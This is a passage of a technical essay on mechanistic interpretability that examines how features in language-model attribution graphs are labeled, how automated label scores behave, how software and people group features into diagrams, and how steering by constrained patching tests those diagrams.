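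The researchers had labeled one feature "sum ends in 5" because what came next in the snippets was always a number ending in 5. The plot showed that the feature actually responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The promoted tokens would have supported the mistake, because the feature does directly raise the scores of numbers that end in 5.

Of the 100 ordered pairs of final digits, 10 have a sum ending in 5: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 3+2, 4+1, 5+0, 6+9, 7+8, 8+7 and 9+6. If the feature fires on 6 and 9 in either order, it is active on two of those ten pairs. Over all 10,000 problems, it would be active on 1,000 if the label "sum ends in 5" were correct, but it is active on 200.

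All 200 of those problems fit the wrong label, so none of the activating texts contradict it. The other 800, on which the feature does not activate, show that the label is wrong, but a labeler who reads only activating texts never sees them.

The activating texts could still have made the label look implausible. If the feature fired on any sum ending in 5, and all ten pairs were equally common, the chance that five snippets would all involve a 6 and a 9 is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. But a labeler would notice this only by comparing the digits. The graph can also show that the label is wrong, because a feature whose inputs come straight from features for the two numbers can't fire on every pair with a given sum.

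Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to distinguish features that track the approximate size of a sum with different precision. Suppose one feature responds to sums from 88 to 97, which covers 935 of the 10,000 problems, and another responds to sums from 80 to 105, which covers 2,389. If both are most active near the middle of their range, their strongest examples will all be sums in the low 90s, and a labeler could easily call both "sum near 92".

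Some features also looked more specialized than they were because certain inputs were common in the dataset. For example, a feature might respond whenever someone adds a number to itself. If most such sums in the dataset are "1 + 1" and "2 + 2", a labeler might conclude that it responds to very small sums and not expect it to activate on 48 + 48.

### How a wrong label misleads

The wrong label on the addition feature is too broad because it covers inputs that don't activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from ordinary language, in which a feature that responds to "don't stop" or "can't stop" gets the label "stop". The paper says this problem worsens as features become sparser and more specific. A reader who trusts an overly broad label will expect a mechanism to run on prompts where it doesn't. For instance, someone who sees a "sum ends in 5" box in the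 diagram for 36 + 59 would expect the same feature to help with 42 + 33, but it isn't active there, and the model has to reach the 5 another way.

When a label is too narrow, the feature also fires on texts that the label excludes. Suppose analysts label a feature "requests for malware" because most of the texts that activate it are such requests, but it also fires on homework questions about computer security. If the feature promotes refusals, the model may refuse to help a student, which nobody relying on the label would expect. The small samples and skewed datasets described above tend to produce labels that are too narrow.

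A label can also describe the input when the feature's role lies in the output. Suppose a late-layer feature is active on "the" and "of" in sentences that are about to name a river, and promotes the names of rivers. Someone who looked only at the highlighted words might label it "articles and prepositions". A reader would then expect it to be active in almost every sentence, and would not know that suppressing it could stop the model from naming a river. The labelers of the addition feature made the reverse mistake. They relied on what came after the feature fired and missed what made it fire. An accurate label would say that it responds to final digits 6 and 9 and promotes numbers ending in 5.

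Finally, a label may fit only a feature's strongest activations. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations often occur on several unrelated things. An analyst who read only the strongest examples of the "synergy" feature in their Michael Jordan group would label it "synergy", which would not explain why it is active in a question about basketball.

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead researchers about what it represents. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top texts from one dataset often suggested a simple concept, but its top texts from another dataset suggested a different one.

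### How researchers score labels

People can't check millions of labels by hand, so researchers usually have a language model test them. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 for single neurons. One model wrote a label, and another used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This method, called simulation, takes a lot of computation because the model has to make a prediction for every token.

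In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less compute. In detection, the judge is given the label and a set of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge is given texts with certain tokens marked, and predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a detection score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines this score as the share of test texts that the judge classifies correctly. When half of the texts activate the feature, random guessing gives 0.5.

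*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses this kind of test on a language model designed so that only a few neurons in each layer are active at once. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the texts that activated the neuron most strongly, then classified 20 new texts, 10 of which activated the neuron. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.565 for a narrower one. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* tests each label on 50 texts that activate the feature, spread over ten levels of activation, and 50 others. Transcoder features scored higher than sparse autoencoder features on both detection and fuzzing.

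These tests are much better at catching some faults than others. Take the wrong label on the addition feature, and assume that the judge applies it perfectly. All activating texts fit the label, so the judge gets them right. The score then depends on where the silent texts come from:

| Silent texts | Silent texts judged correctly | Detection score of "sum ends in 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text without sums | 100% | 1.00 |
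| Random sums on which the feature is silent | 92% | 0.96 |
| Only sums ending in 5 | 0% | 0.50 |

The correct label would score 1.00 in every row. In the middle row, 8 of the 98 silent pairs of digits add up to a number ending in 5, and the judge gets only those wrong. A researcher would have to choose silent texts that fit the label to expose the error, but tests usually draw silent texts at random.

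Simulation would do better if it covered every sum equally. The correlation between the label's ten active pairs and the feature's two is about 0.43, well below the 1.00 of a perfect label. But *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* computed its simulation scores only on activating texts, where the wrong label would rarely lead to a wrong prediction.

All these methods test when a feature is active, so they can miss a label that is wrong about how the feature affects the output. For an output feature, a better test is whether a judge can use the label to predict which tokens the feature promotes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a study that scored all 4,096 features of one sparse autoencoder both ways, by activations and by effects on the output tokens. It also reports that activation-based scores fall in later layers, possibly because features there need to be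 judged by their effects on the output. Researchers can also steer a feature and see whether the output changes as the label implies.

### How stable the scores are

A score is of little use for judging a label if it depends mostly on which texts the researcher sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this for sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They scored the same features repeatedly, changing one choice at a time, and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 means that the score depends only on the feature, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor.

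Detection was the most stable method overall, but when the researchers changed only the random draw of activating texts, its reliability was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. When they changed the collection of texts, it was 0.15 and 0.41. Some of the variation between collections may be real, because a feature for legal language could reasonably score differently on computer code, but scores also varied between two collections of general web text. Changing the model that wrote the label mattered much less, with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.85. This suggests that the choice of texts has a large effect on a label's score, whichever model writes it.

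Fuzzing had low reliability (0.24 and 0.27) even when the researchers reworded the labels without changing their meaning. Simulation scores stayed reliable under rewording but depended heavily on which texts were sampled.

Across four collections of text, the average detection score for Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688, even though the scores of individual features moved up and down. An average over hundreds of features can therefore be fairly repeatable when the score of any one feature is not. This is a problem for attribution graphs because a diagram depends on a few dozen particular features. If an analyst reports that the "Texas" feature scored 0.9, another sample of texts could well have given a much lower score.

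The study covered only sparse autoencoders, and it tested whether the scores are repeatable, not whether they measure interpretability. Transcoder labels go through the same kind of pipeline, so I expect similar problems, but the size of the effect could differ.

### Features that miss texts they should match

A label can describe a feature's activating texts perfectly and still predict poorly which new texts will activate it, because the feature may respond to only some of the texts that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without writing labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and measured the fraction that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

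One study tested 2,061 features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most had high sensitivity, meaning that they fired on most new texts containing their concept. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. These 82 features looked easy to interpret but did not reliably indicate whether the concept was present.

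The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing where each came from. These readers judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83% for real activating texts. This is good evidence that the features failed to activate on texts that looked right to a human reader.

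A feature with low sensitivity does not respond to the pattern that readers see in its examples, but that doesn't prove the feature is arbitrary. It might respond to a more precise pattern, or have holes like those that feature absorption creates. For example, if the language model had imitated the snippets for the addition feature by writing sums that end in 5, only about a fifth would have activated it, but a person who shared the original labelers' mistake would have judged them all good matches.

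Either way, a prediction based on the apparent pattern will fail. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it fires on all of them, its role in one graph may show how the model handles harmful requests in general. If it fires on only some, the graph shows only how the model handles requests like the one the researcher traced.

Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 for sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has many more features in total, but Tian and colleagues did not test CLTs, so the trend may not carry over. They also left out rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the text. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, and the rest may be simpler than average.

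In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the language model an automated description of each feature along with the examples. The new texts then activated the feature less often. After reading some of these texts, the researchers concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general, like the addition label.

### High scores for untrained models

Labels can also score well on features that have nothing to do with what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

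In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones. In a control where each word received a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

The control points to a likely reason. In a random transformer, a given word usually still starts from the same embedding, and the layers preserve enough of the difference between words for an autoencoder to find it. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to label correctly, even though the model has learned nothing about Tuesdays. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.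 In the randomized models, later-layer features mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens.

Later studies mostly support the result. *SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B and found only slightly higher scores for the trained model. It also warned that its tests were designed to compare autoencoders on the same model, so using them to compare different models may be misleading. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that detection scores could also be high for a randomly initialized GPT-2, even though its features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. The paper suggests using such recurrence as an extra check on whether features reflect the model.

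Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the encoder vectors, which determine what each feature responds to, at random values throughout training. In others, they fixed the decoder vectors or kept them close to their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They did only one training run for this score, so the 0.03 gap may be noise.

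Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't guarantee that a method has found learned computation. They don't claim that features of trained models are meaningless. The result is less damaging to attribution graphs than it may seem, because a random transformer has no useful behavior to trace, while the features in a graph of a trained model come with computed effects on a real answer, which researchers can test by steering. The scores support a label's description of which texts activate a feature, but they provide hardly any evidence that the feature is a step in the model's reasoning, which needs other evidence.

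### Using imperfect labels

Ameisen and colleagues write that the labels they give features are typically "much too coarse to account for their precise activation profiles", and they list this gap as a major source of error alongside the error nodes. Unlike error nodes, this gap doesn't affect the completeness or replacement scores, which count a feature as fully explained even if its label is badly wrong.

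Their defense is that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs. This is plausible because relabeling a feature doesn't change the edges, and the many labels in a graph can support one another. If ten features have labels related to Texas, receive input from "Dallas" and promote "Austin", a few errors in the details would probably not overturn the conclusion that the model represents something about Texas.

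The defense works best for the prompt the researcher traced. The sum of 36 and 59 does end in 5, so the wrong label is still true of that prompt, and the diagram's account of how the final digit reaches the output is roughly right. A label that is too broad will often be harmless in this way, because it fits the traced prompt. The mistake appears only when someone applies the diagram to another sum.

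An analyst who wants to make claims about new prompts can run some of them through the model and check whether the labeled features are active. The most useful prompts fit the label but differ from the activating texts in every other way the analyst can think of, such as 42 + 33 for "sum ends in 5". This check would have exposed the addition error immediately. It needs no judge model and takes far less work than tracing and grouping a new graph.

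For less structured concepts, it is hard to know which differences to test. Ameisen and colleagues note that a model may have dozens of refusal features that differ only in degree, and they expect labels to be much worse there than in arithmetic. They think researchers will need finer distinctions, perhaps from the geometry of the features or from automated labelers that outperform people. Until then, the label "harmful request" may fit the request the researcher traced without anyone knowing which other requests would activate the same features.

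## Automated annotation compared with human annotation

Two people could group and label the features of the same pruned graph differently and end up with different diagrams. None of the papers discussed here had two people annotate the same graph independently, so they give no figure for how closely careful annotators agree. Software can now group and label features too, and comparing its diagrams with hand-made ones gives some idea of how much a diagram depends on its annotator.

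### How the software forms groups

Three systems from 2026 rely on different evidence about a feature. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, uses what causes the feature to fire and how it affects the output. Probe prompting, by Birardi and Paulo, uses the feature's responses to a few related prompts. Patel and colleagues' system uses written descriptions of features.

ADAG can in principle handle any kind of unit, but the researchers ran it on the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. It traces a graph for each of many related prompts, such as the capital question for cities in different states. For every neuron in a graph, it computes an attribution profile, which lists how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Both measures include indirect effects through other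 neurons.

Arora and colleagues wanted this evidence because activating texts and promoted tokens show only a neuron's immediate surroundings. They found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

To compare neurons $i$ and $j$ on a prompt, ADAG measures how similar their input lists are and how similar their output lists are. Both similarities are cosines, which run from −1 to 1, and ADAG sets negative ones to zero. It combines the results, $a_{ij}$ for inputs and $c_{ij}$ for outputs, by their harmonic mean:

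$$s_{ij} = \frac{2\,a_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{a_{ij} + c_{ij}}$$

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.5, a plain average would be 0.2, which still links them weakly. ADAG's harmonic mean is 0 because the neurons push the output in opposite directions. ADAG would therefore tend to separate features like the four in the acronym graph that describe an initial N but have edges of opposite sign.

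ADAG averages the similarity $s_{ij}$ between two neurons over the prompts where both appear. Spectral clustering then treats these averages as the strengths of links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for state capitals and 256 for addition.

The clusters were scored on three desired properties of a supernode: similar functions, balanced sizes, and no mixing of opposite effects. With 64 clusters, almost no pair of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. But the clusters were only weakly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Another variant reached 0.27, but its cluster sizes were much less even and it mixed opposite effects in 5% of pairs. The three properties thus favor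 different clusterings, so someone has to decide which matters most.

Probe prompting works on CLT features in Gemma-2-2B. It keeps the most influential features in a graph, up to 95% of the cumulative influence. A language model picks out the main concepts in the traced prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The software records where each feature fires on these probes and applies fixed rules:

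- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word.
- A feature that peaks mostly on function words such as "is" and "the", from layer 7 onward, is a "say" feature, named after a nearby content word.
- A feature that fires diffusely across whole prompts represents a relationship.
- Most of the others represent concepts.

On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature seemed to respond to "is". On the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Grouping the Dallas features this way produced eight supernodes, which make up the 458-feature diagram compared with the hand-made one earlier. Its completeness score, 0.83, is also higher than the hand-made diagram's.

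Patel and colleagues give their feature descriptions to GPT-5 mini in three passes. In the first, GPT-5 mini receives the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups. It then assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally it merges, renames or drops groups. It receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, but not each feature's layer, position or edges. Annotating a graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size.

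### Readability scores

Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with hand-made ones on 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B that Hanna and colleagues had annotated for the *circuit-tracer* library. A language model described each automatic, hand-made and random group, and a judge model then used the descriptions in two tests. In feature detection, the judge had to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the described group. In text detection, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a feature in the group.

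| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 33.7 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 26.9 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features | 207.5 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | | 10% | 50% |

The software seems to have clearly outscored people at feature detection, but the test probably favors it. The software formed its groups from the same feature descriptions that the judge reads, while people could also use the graph's edges. The wrong answer choices also come from features that the annotator left ungrouped, so if a person groups five basketball features and leaves out ten others, some of the wrong choices may be about basketball too. Consistent with this, the software scored between 81 and 83% when it grouped the top 50 to 200 features,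 and reached 93% only when it could group them all.

Hand-made and automated groups scored about the same in text detection. Results were similar with two other judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. But several of the 15 prompts are much alike. Three ask for Michael Jordan's sport in different languages, and another three are analogies about countries.

Because a model wrote all the descriptions, this experiment compares groupings and not the labels people chose. Arora and colleagues compared labels instead, by having an expert and a language model describe the same eight hand-made groups of neurons for the Dallas prompt from the same evidence. Another model then predicted each group's attributions from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real attributions. For inputs, the expert averaged 0.78 and the language model 0.77. For outputs,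 the language model scored higher, 0.81 to 0.65, partly because the researchers used the best of its 20 attempts, as judged by that same score.

Neither experiment measured how many members the groups share, but the sizes alone suggest that their membership often differs. Even if a hand-made group of 5 features were entirely inside an automated group of 26, it would contain only 10 of the larger group's 325 pairs of features.

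The software and the human annotators also named their groups differently. For a prompt asking for the season after spring, the software produced a group called "say summer", while the annotators had a more general group for seasons and times of year. For an analogy pairing Mexico with Spanish and the US with English, the software made separate groups for countries, nationalities and languages, which the annotators had combined into broader ones. All these groupings are readable, and the scores don't show which is right.

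### Redirecting the answer

Birardi and Paulo tested their automated groups with the same swap used on the hand-made Dallas diagram, suppressing another state's features and amplifying the Dallas ones. They counted a swap as successful if the target answer, here "Austin", appeared within the next ten tokens.

This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automated groups, about the same as the 38 with the hand-picked features. It worked for none when the researchers shuffled the labels of the hand-picked features and so amplified the wrong ones. Nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand, so the suppressed features always came from automated groups. The comparison therefore covers only the choice of which Dallas features to amplify.

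On average, the researchers amplified about 96 automated features per attempt but only 4 hand-picked ones. Swaps from Kansas City and Fargo worked only with the hand-picked features, while a swap from Colorado Springs worked only with the automated ones.

The researchers then ran swaps between all 50 states and between entries in three smaller sets of questions about books, products and paintings. They used two controls. One amplified and suppressed random features, matched in number and layer but drawn from outside the relevant groups. The other used the most influential features, up to the same total influence as the labeled ones.

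| Success rate of swaps | States | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups, standard strength | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| All three groups, best strength | 43.1% | 15.6% | 25.8% | 11.1% |
| Best combination of groups and strength | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
| Random features | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Most influential features | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

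The third row contains the paper's main results. To get them, the researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair of prompts, such as state and capital without city. If none worked, they searched for a better steering strength and counted the best result. The controls also got a search over strengths, and the random control took the best of three random sets, but neither could try combinations. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison with the controls. The labeled groups still come out ahead everywhere, but by a wide margin only for states. (The paper also reports a 4.6% success rate for single random sets on the state questions, which can't be reconciled with 0.7% for the best of three under one definition of success. Both are far below the labeled groups.)

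Most of the gain in the third row comes from choosing which groups to combine. For books, this alone raised the success rate from 6.7% to 76.7%, and changing the strength added only one percentage point. Including the groups for the entity named in the prompt, such as the city or the fictional character, usually lowered the success rate.

This extra freedom may make the test unfair, or it may be what good labels provide, since leaving out the city features requires knowing which they are. An abandoned version of the Dallas test supports the second view. In that version, the researchers kept the automated labels on the most influential features so that they could also try combinations of those labels. Swaps succeeded for 63% of states with the top 21 features and 82% with the top 200, compared with 6% and 2% without the labels. Sorting features into roughly the right categories helped a great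 deal, but the exact set of features mattered much less.

Removing the original answer was much easier than redirecting it. In the standard test, random features suppressed the original answer more often than labeled ones in three of the four sets: 88% against 64% for books, 87% against 64% for products, and 74% against 38% for paintings. If the answer disappears when a researcher suppresses a group, this is therefore weak evidence that the group was well chosen, because disturbing enough random features can have the same effect.

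ADAG has a different problem, which is that a cluster's name doesn't reliably indicate how the cluster affects the model's answer. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a rushed user with five leftover pills asks what to take, and Llama gives harmful advice about 28% of the time. They switched off several clusters, one at a time. Without "pills safety redirect", harmful advice rose to 88%, as the name suggests. But without "medication safety deflection" it fell to 0%, and without "unsafe pill advice framing" it rose to 56%. Most readers would probably have expected the opposite in both cases.

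### Finding known and unknown steps

The automated annotation software of Patel and colleagues missed the intermediate state or country on only 3 of their 100 Dallas-style prompts. In two of these, the pruned graph contained suitable features, but the software didn't group them. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups that the software found lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

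This is a good result for a familiar mechanism, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the software's instructions steered it toward the same thing to some extent. The instructions are to drop groups unconnected to the prompt's reasoning, keep intermediate steps, and lean toward keeping neighboring states. They also include "say California" as an example of a good name. The earlier objection that people group features with an explanation already in mind applies here too.

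The researchers also tried prompts where they had no mechanism in mind. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read ten of the highest-rated. Two seemed worth following up. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". The graph had groups related to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The software can evidently reveal things that nobody had specified in advance, but two out of a thousand is a low yield, and it isn't clear how many interesting graphs the rating missed.

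Patel and colleagues ran the software on about 200 addition prompts, expecting groups for steps such as adding the last digits or estimating the size of the sum. A language model judged that only 12 of the resulting 1,885 groups named any such mechanism. About 65% named tokens in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 29% were for outputting a number. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection, higher than the hand-made groups in the main experiment. Patel and colleagues conclude that their scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

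ADAG did better at finding the structure of addition. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in Llama and found clusters for sums near 42 and for even sums, among others. ADAG probably did better because it compares neurons on every sum, whereas a feature's activating texts come from ordinary documents, which contain few sums. The clusters have sensible names, but switching off or doubling single clusters on 18 + 24 never changed Llama's top answer from 42, perhaps because the model has several ways to reach the sum.

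### Neurons and transcoder features

The choice of units also affects the diagram. On the capital prompts, Patel and colleagues' software could group a much smaller share of Gemma-2-2B's own neurons than of its transcoder features. The researchers therefore gave it 150 neurons per graph, and it grouped about as many neurons (32) as features (27).

Some groups were missing from the neuron diagrams. For Burlington, the neuron diagram lacked the Vermont group that appeared in the transcoder diagram, so it didn't show the intermediate step. For Wilmington, Delaware, the neuron diagram lacked groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. These are only two examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the neuron diagrams included the intermediate step.

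The software may have grouped a smaller share of neurons partly because the neuron list was longer, and a longer list includes weaker units, which are harder to group. On the 15 hand-annotated graphs, the software grouped 54% of the top 50 transcoder features but 45% of the top 150. The 45% is still about twice the 22% for neurons, so the longer list probably isn't the whole explanation.

Many neurons may have no clean concept that a model can find by reading their activating texts, but that doesn't show they have none. ADAG groups neurons by their effects. On the Dallas prompt in Llama, removing one of its clusters changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas", and removing another lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. A neuron that looks meaningless from its activating texts can still belong to a group with a clear effect.

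### The same prompt in four diagrams

Researchers have annotated the Dallas question so often that we can compare the results, although they used different models and somewhat different wording.

| Annotator | Model and units | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, by hand | Claude 3.5 Haiku, CLT features | capital, state, Dallas, Texas, say a capital, say Austin |
| Earlier study by the ADAG team, by hand | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | the same six, plus location and say a location |
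| Birardi and Paulo, by software | Gemma-2-2B, CLT features | capital, state, Dallas, Texas, Austin, Say (capital), Say (Texas), Say (Austin) |
| ADAG, by software | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 25 clusters, including "Dallas Texas" and "capital city first token" |

The first three look very similar, which is some evidence that these groups aren't just one person's invention. But the annotators weren't independent, since the later ones knew the original diagram. Groups with similar names can also contain different kinds of features. "Say a capital" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's diagram is for features that promote the names of capital cities, while "Say (capital)" in the Gemma diagram got its name from features that fire just before the word "capital".

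ADAG's diagram has one cluster for "Dallas Texas", and none of the other 24 is named for Texas. This matters for the argument about two-step reasoning, because the step from city to state, which the other diagrams show as an arrow, seems to happen inside one cluster. This may happen because an attribution profile records where an effect starts and ends but not the steps in between. A Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron both get their input from the word "Dallas" and both push toward "Austin", so their profiles could look almost the same even if one neuron activates the other.

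ADAG's labels are also sometimes inconsistent. The paper's appendix names the clusters for the capital questions in two tables, and the names often differ. The cluster called "Los Angeles California" in one table has the same number as "state tokens" in the other, and "small state names" becomes "Delaware Wyoming". These are presumably the same clusters, labeled twice from slightly different evidence. A reader would expect a cluster called "state tokens" to be active for every state, but one called "Los Angeles California" to be active only for California.

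### Whether there is one correct grouping

Hand-made groups of 5 features and automated groups of 26 are equally readable as measured by text detection. Sets of 4 features redirect the model about as often as sets of 96. So we cannot tell from these scores which grouping is correct, if any is.

Passing a readability or steering test shows only that a grouping is one of many acceptable ones. A readability test checks whether someone can recognize a group's members from its description. An annotator could split a coherent group into two with narrower names, or merge two related groups under a broader name, and the results could still pass. A steering test checks whether a group has enough influence over the model's answer. If a few features already have enough, a group that adds dozens of weaker ones may still pass. Passing does provide some evidence for a grouping, because random groups fail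 both tests badly.

Defenders of supernodes can reply that there is no reason to expect a single correct grouping. A map of the United States can show regions, states or counties, and all of these can be accurate. Birardi and Paulo's analysis of their own method gives some support to this. When they moved each of the main cutoffs in their rules by 10%, at most 1.5% of features changed roles. But when they clustered the same measurements without the rules, three methods suggested 8, 10 and 13 clusters where the rules have four roles. They describe the four roles as a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure. (The paper also lists sensitivity to its thresholds as unmeasured. The check covered only how features are assigned roles, and nobody has measured whether different thresholds would change the diagrams or the swap results.)

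I think the reply is right about some pairs of groupings but not all. Two maps at different scales agree if each large area is made up of whole smaller ones. Similarly, if one annotator has separate Dallas and Texas groups and another combines them, the groupings are compatible. The coarser diagram is less informative about the two steps but doesn't contradict the finer one. In other cases, groups overlap without one containing the other. If one annotator groups features by the word they respond to and another by the answer they promote, a feature that responds to "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" might go with other Dallas features in one diagram and with "say Austin" features in the other. Both groupings may be useful, but their arrows connect different sets of features, so a reader can't convert one diagram into the other.

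Even a compatible grouping can be too coarse for a particular claim. ADAG's "Dallas Texas" cluster is enough to show that Llama uses the city to choose the answer, but not that the model works out the state first. Supporting that claim requires a diagram that separates Dallas from Texas and a reason for separating them, such as evidence that the Texas features can be changed independently of the Dallas ones.

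Software could now produce the second, independent grouping suggested earlier as a guard against hindsight. Researchers could run all three systems on the same graph, which none of these papers does, and first test the groups on which the systems disagree.

Comparing human annotators with each other in the same way would give a baseline for the software results. Several researchers could annotate the same pruned graphs without seeing each other's work or any published diagram. We could then measure how often two people group the same pair of features together, and whether they would make the same predictions about a new prompt. If people disagreed with each other as much as they disagree with the software, its unfamiliar groupings would be no reason to distrust it, but we would have to trust any single hand-made diagram less.

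## Testing the finished diagram by steering

Researchers can check the diagram against the underlying model by steering, whoever grouped and labeled the features. They change the features in one box, run the real model on the same prompt, and observe whether the other boxes and the output change as the arrows predict. The strength of this evidence depends on how they change the features, because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers at once.

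### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Subtracting a feature's decoder vector at each layer while the model runs counts the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 2 units of some signal to the MLP output of layer 2 and 2 more to that of layer 3. In the underlying model, the layer 3 MLP may write its 2 units only because it reads the 2 units from layer 2. Subtracting 2 at layer 2 then also drops the layer 3 MLP's output to 0. Subtracting another 2 at layer 3 brings that output to −2, which reverses the signal the researcher meant to remove. Ameisen and colleagues note that the excess subtraction could become large over many layers.

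Their solution, constrained patching, fixes the changed MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose the features to steer, a factor $M$ by which to multiply their activations, and a range of layers.
3. For every layer $\ell$ in the range, compute a new MLP output from the recorded one, where $a_s$ is the activation of the steered feature: $\tilde y^\ell = y^\ell + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$
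4. Run the model again, holding the attention patterns at their recorded values and the MLP outputs in the range at their new ones. After the range, each MLP computes its own output from the altered residual stream.

A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses its contribution. In the example, constrained patching with a factor of 0 sets the outputs of layers 2 and 3 to 0. The layer 3 MLP's output can't change in response, so no effect is counted twice.

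The drawback is that knock-on effects cannot appear inside the range. If a feature in layer 3 switches off and the range runs to layer 5, the model still gets the precomputed outputs at layers 4 and 5, as if that feature had stayed on. A range that covered every layer would keep the MLPs from responding at all, and a range that ends early leaves out whatever the steered feature writes directly to later layers, so no single range captures a feature's whole effect.

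Iterative patching allows knock-on effects inside the patched range of layers. Software recomputes the features that read from those layers and inserts the resulting residual stream into the model at the end of the range. But each round of encoding and decoding adds error, and the test uses the transcoder to compute the knock-on effects when it is meant to check whether the transcoder gets them right. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching to check arrows for the simpler reason that it changes less at once.

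### Which effects come for free

Suppose that, according to the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the score of token X. A researcher reverses A, and B switches off. This looks like confirmation of the arrow from A to B, but it was nearly certain in advance. Inside the range, the residual stream changes only where the researcher changed it, and frozen attention carries those changes forward linearly. The input to B therefore changes by

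$$\Delta h_B = (M-1)\,A_{A \to B}$$

which is just the edge from the graph times a number. If the edge is 3 and the factor is −1, B's input falls by 6, however the model's own MLPs would have reacted. Normalization can make some difference, since the graph treats its denominators as constants. Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects, and certain to do so when the range ends at B's layer.

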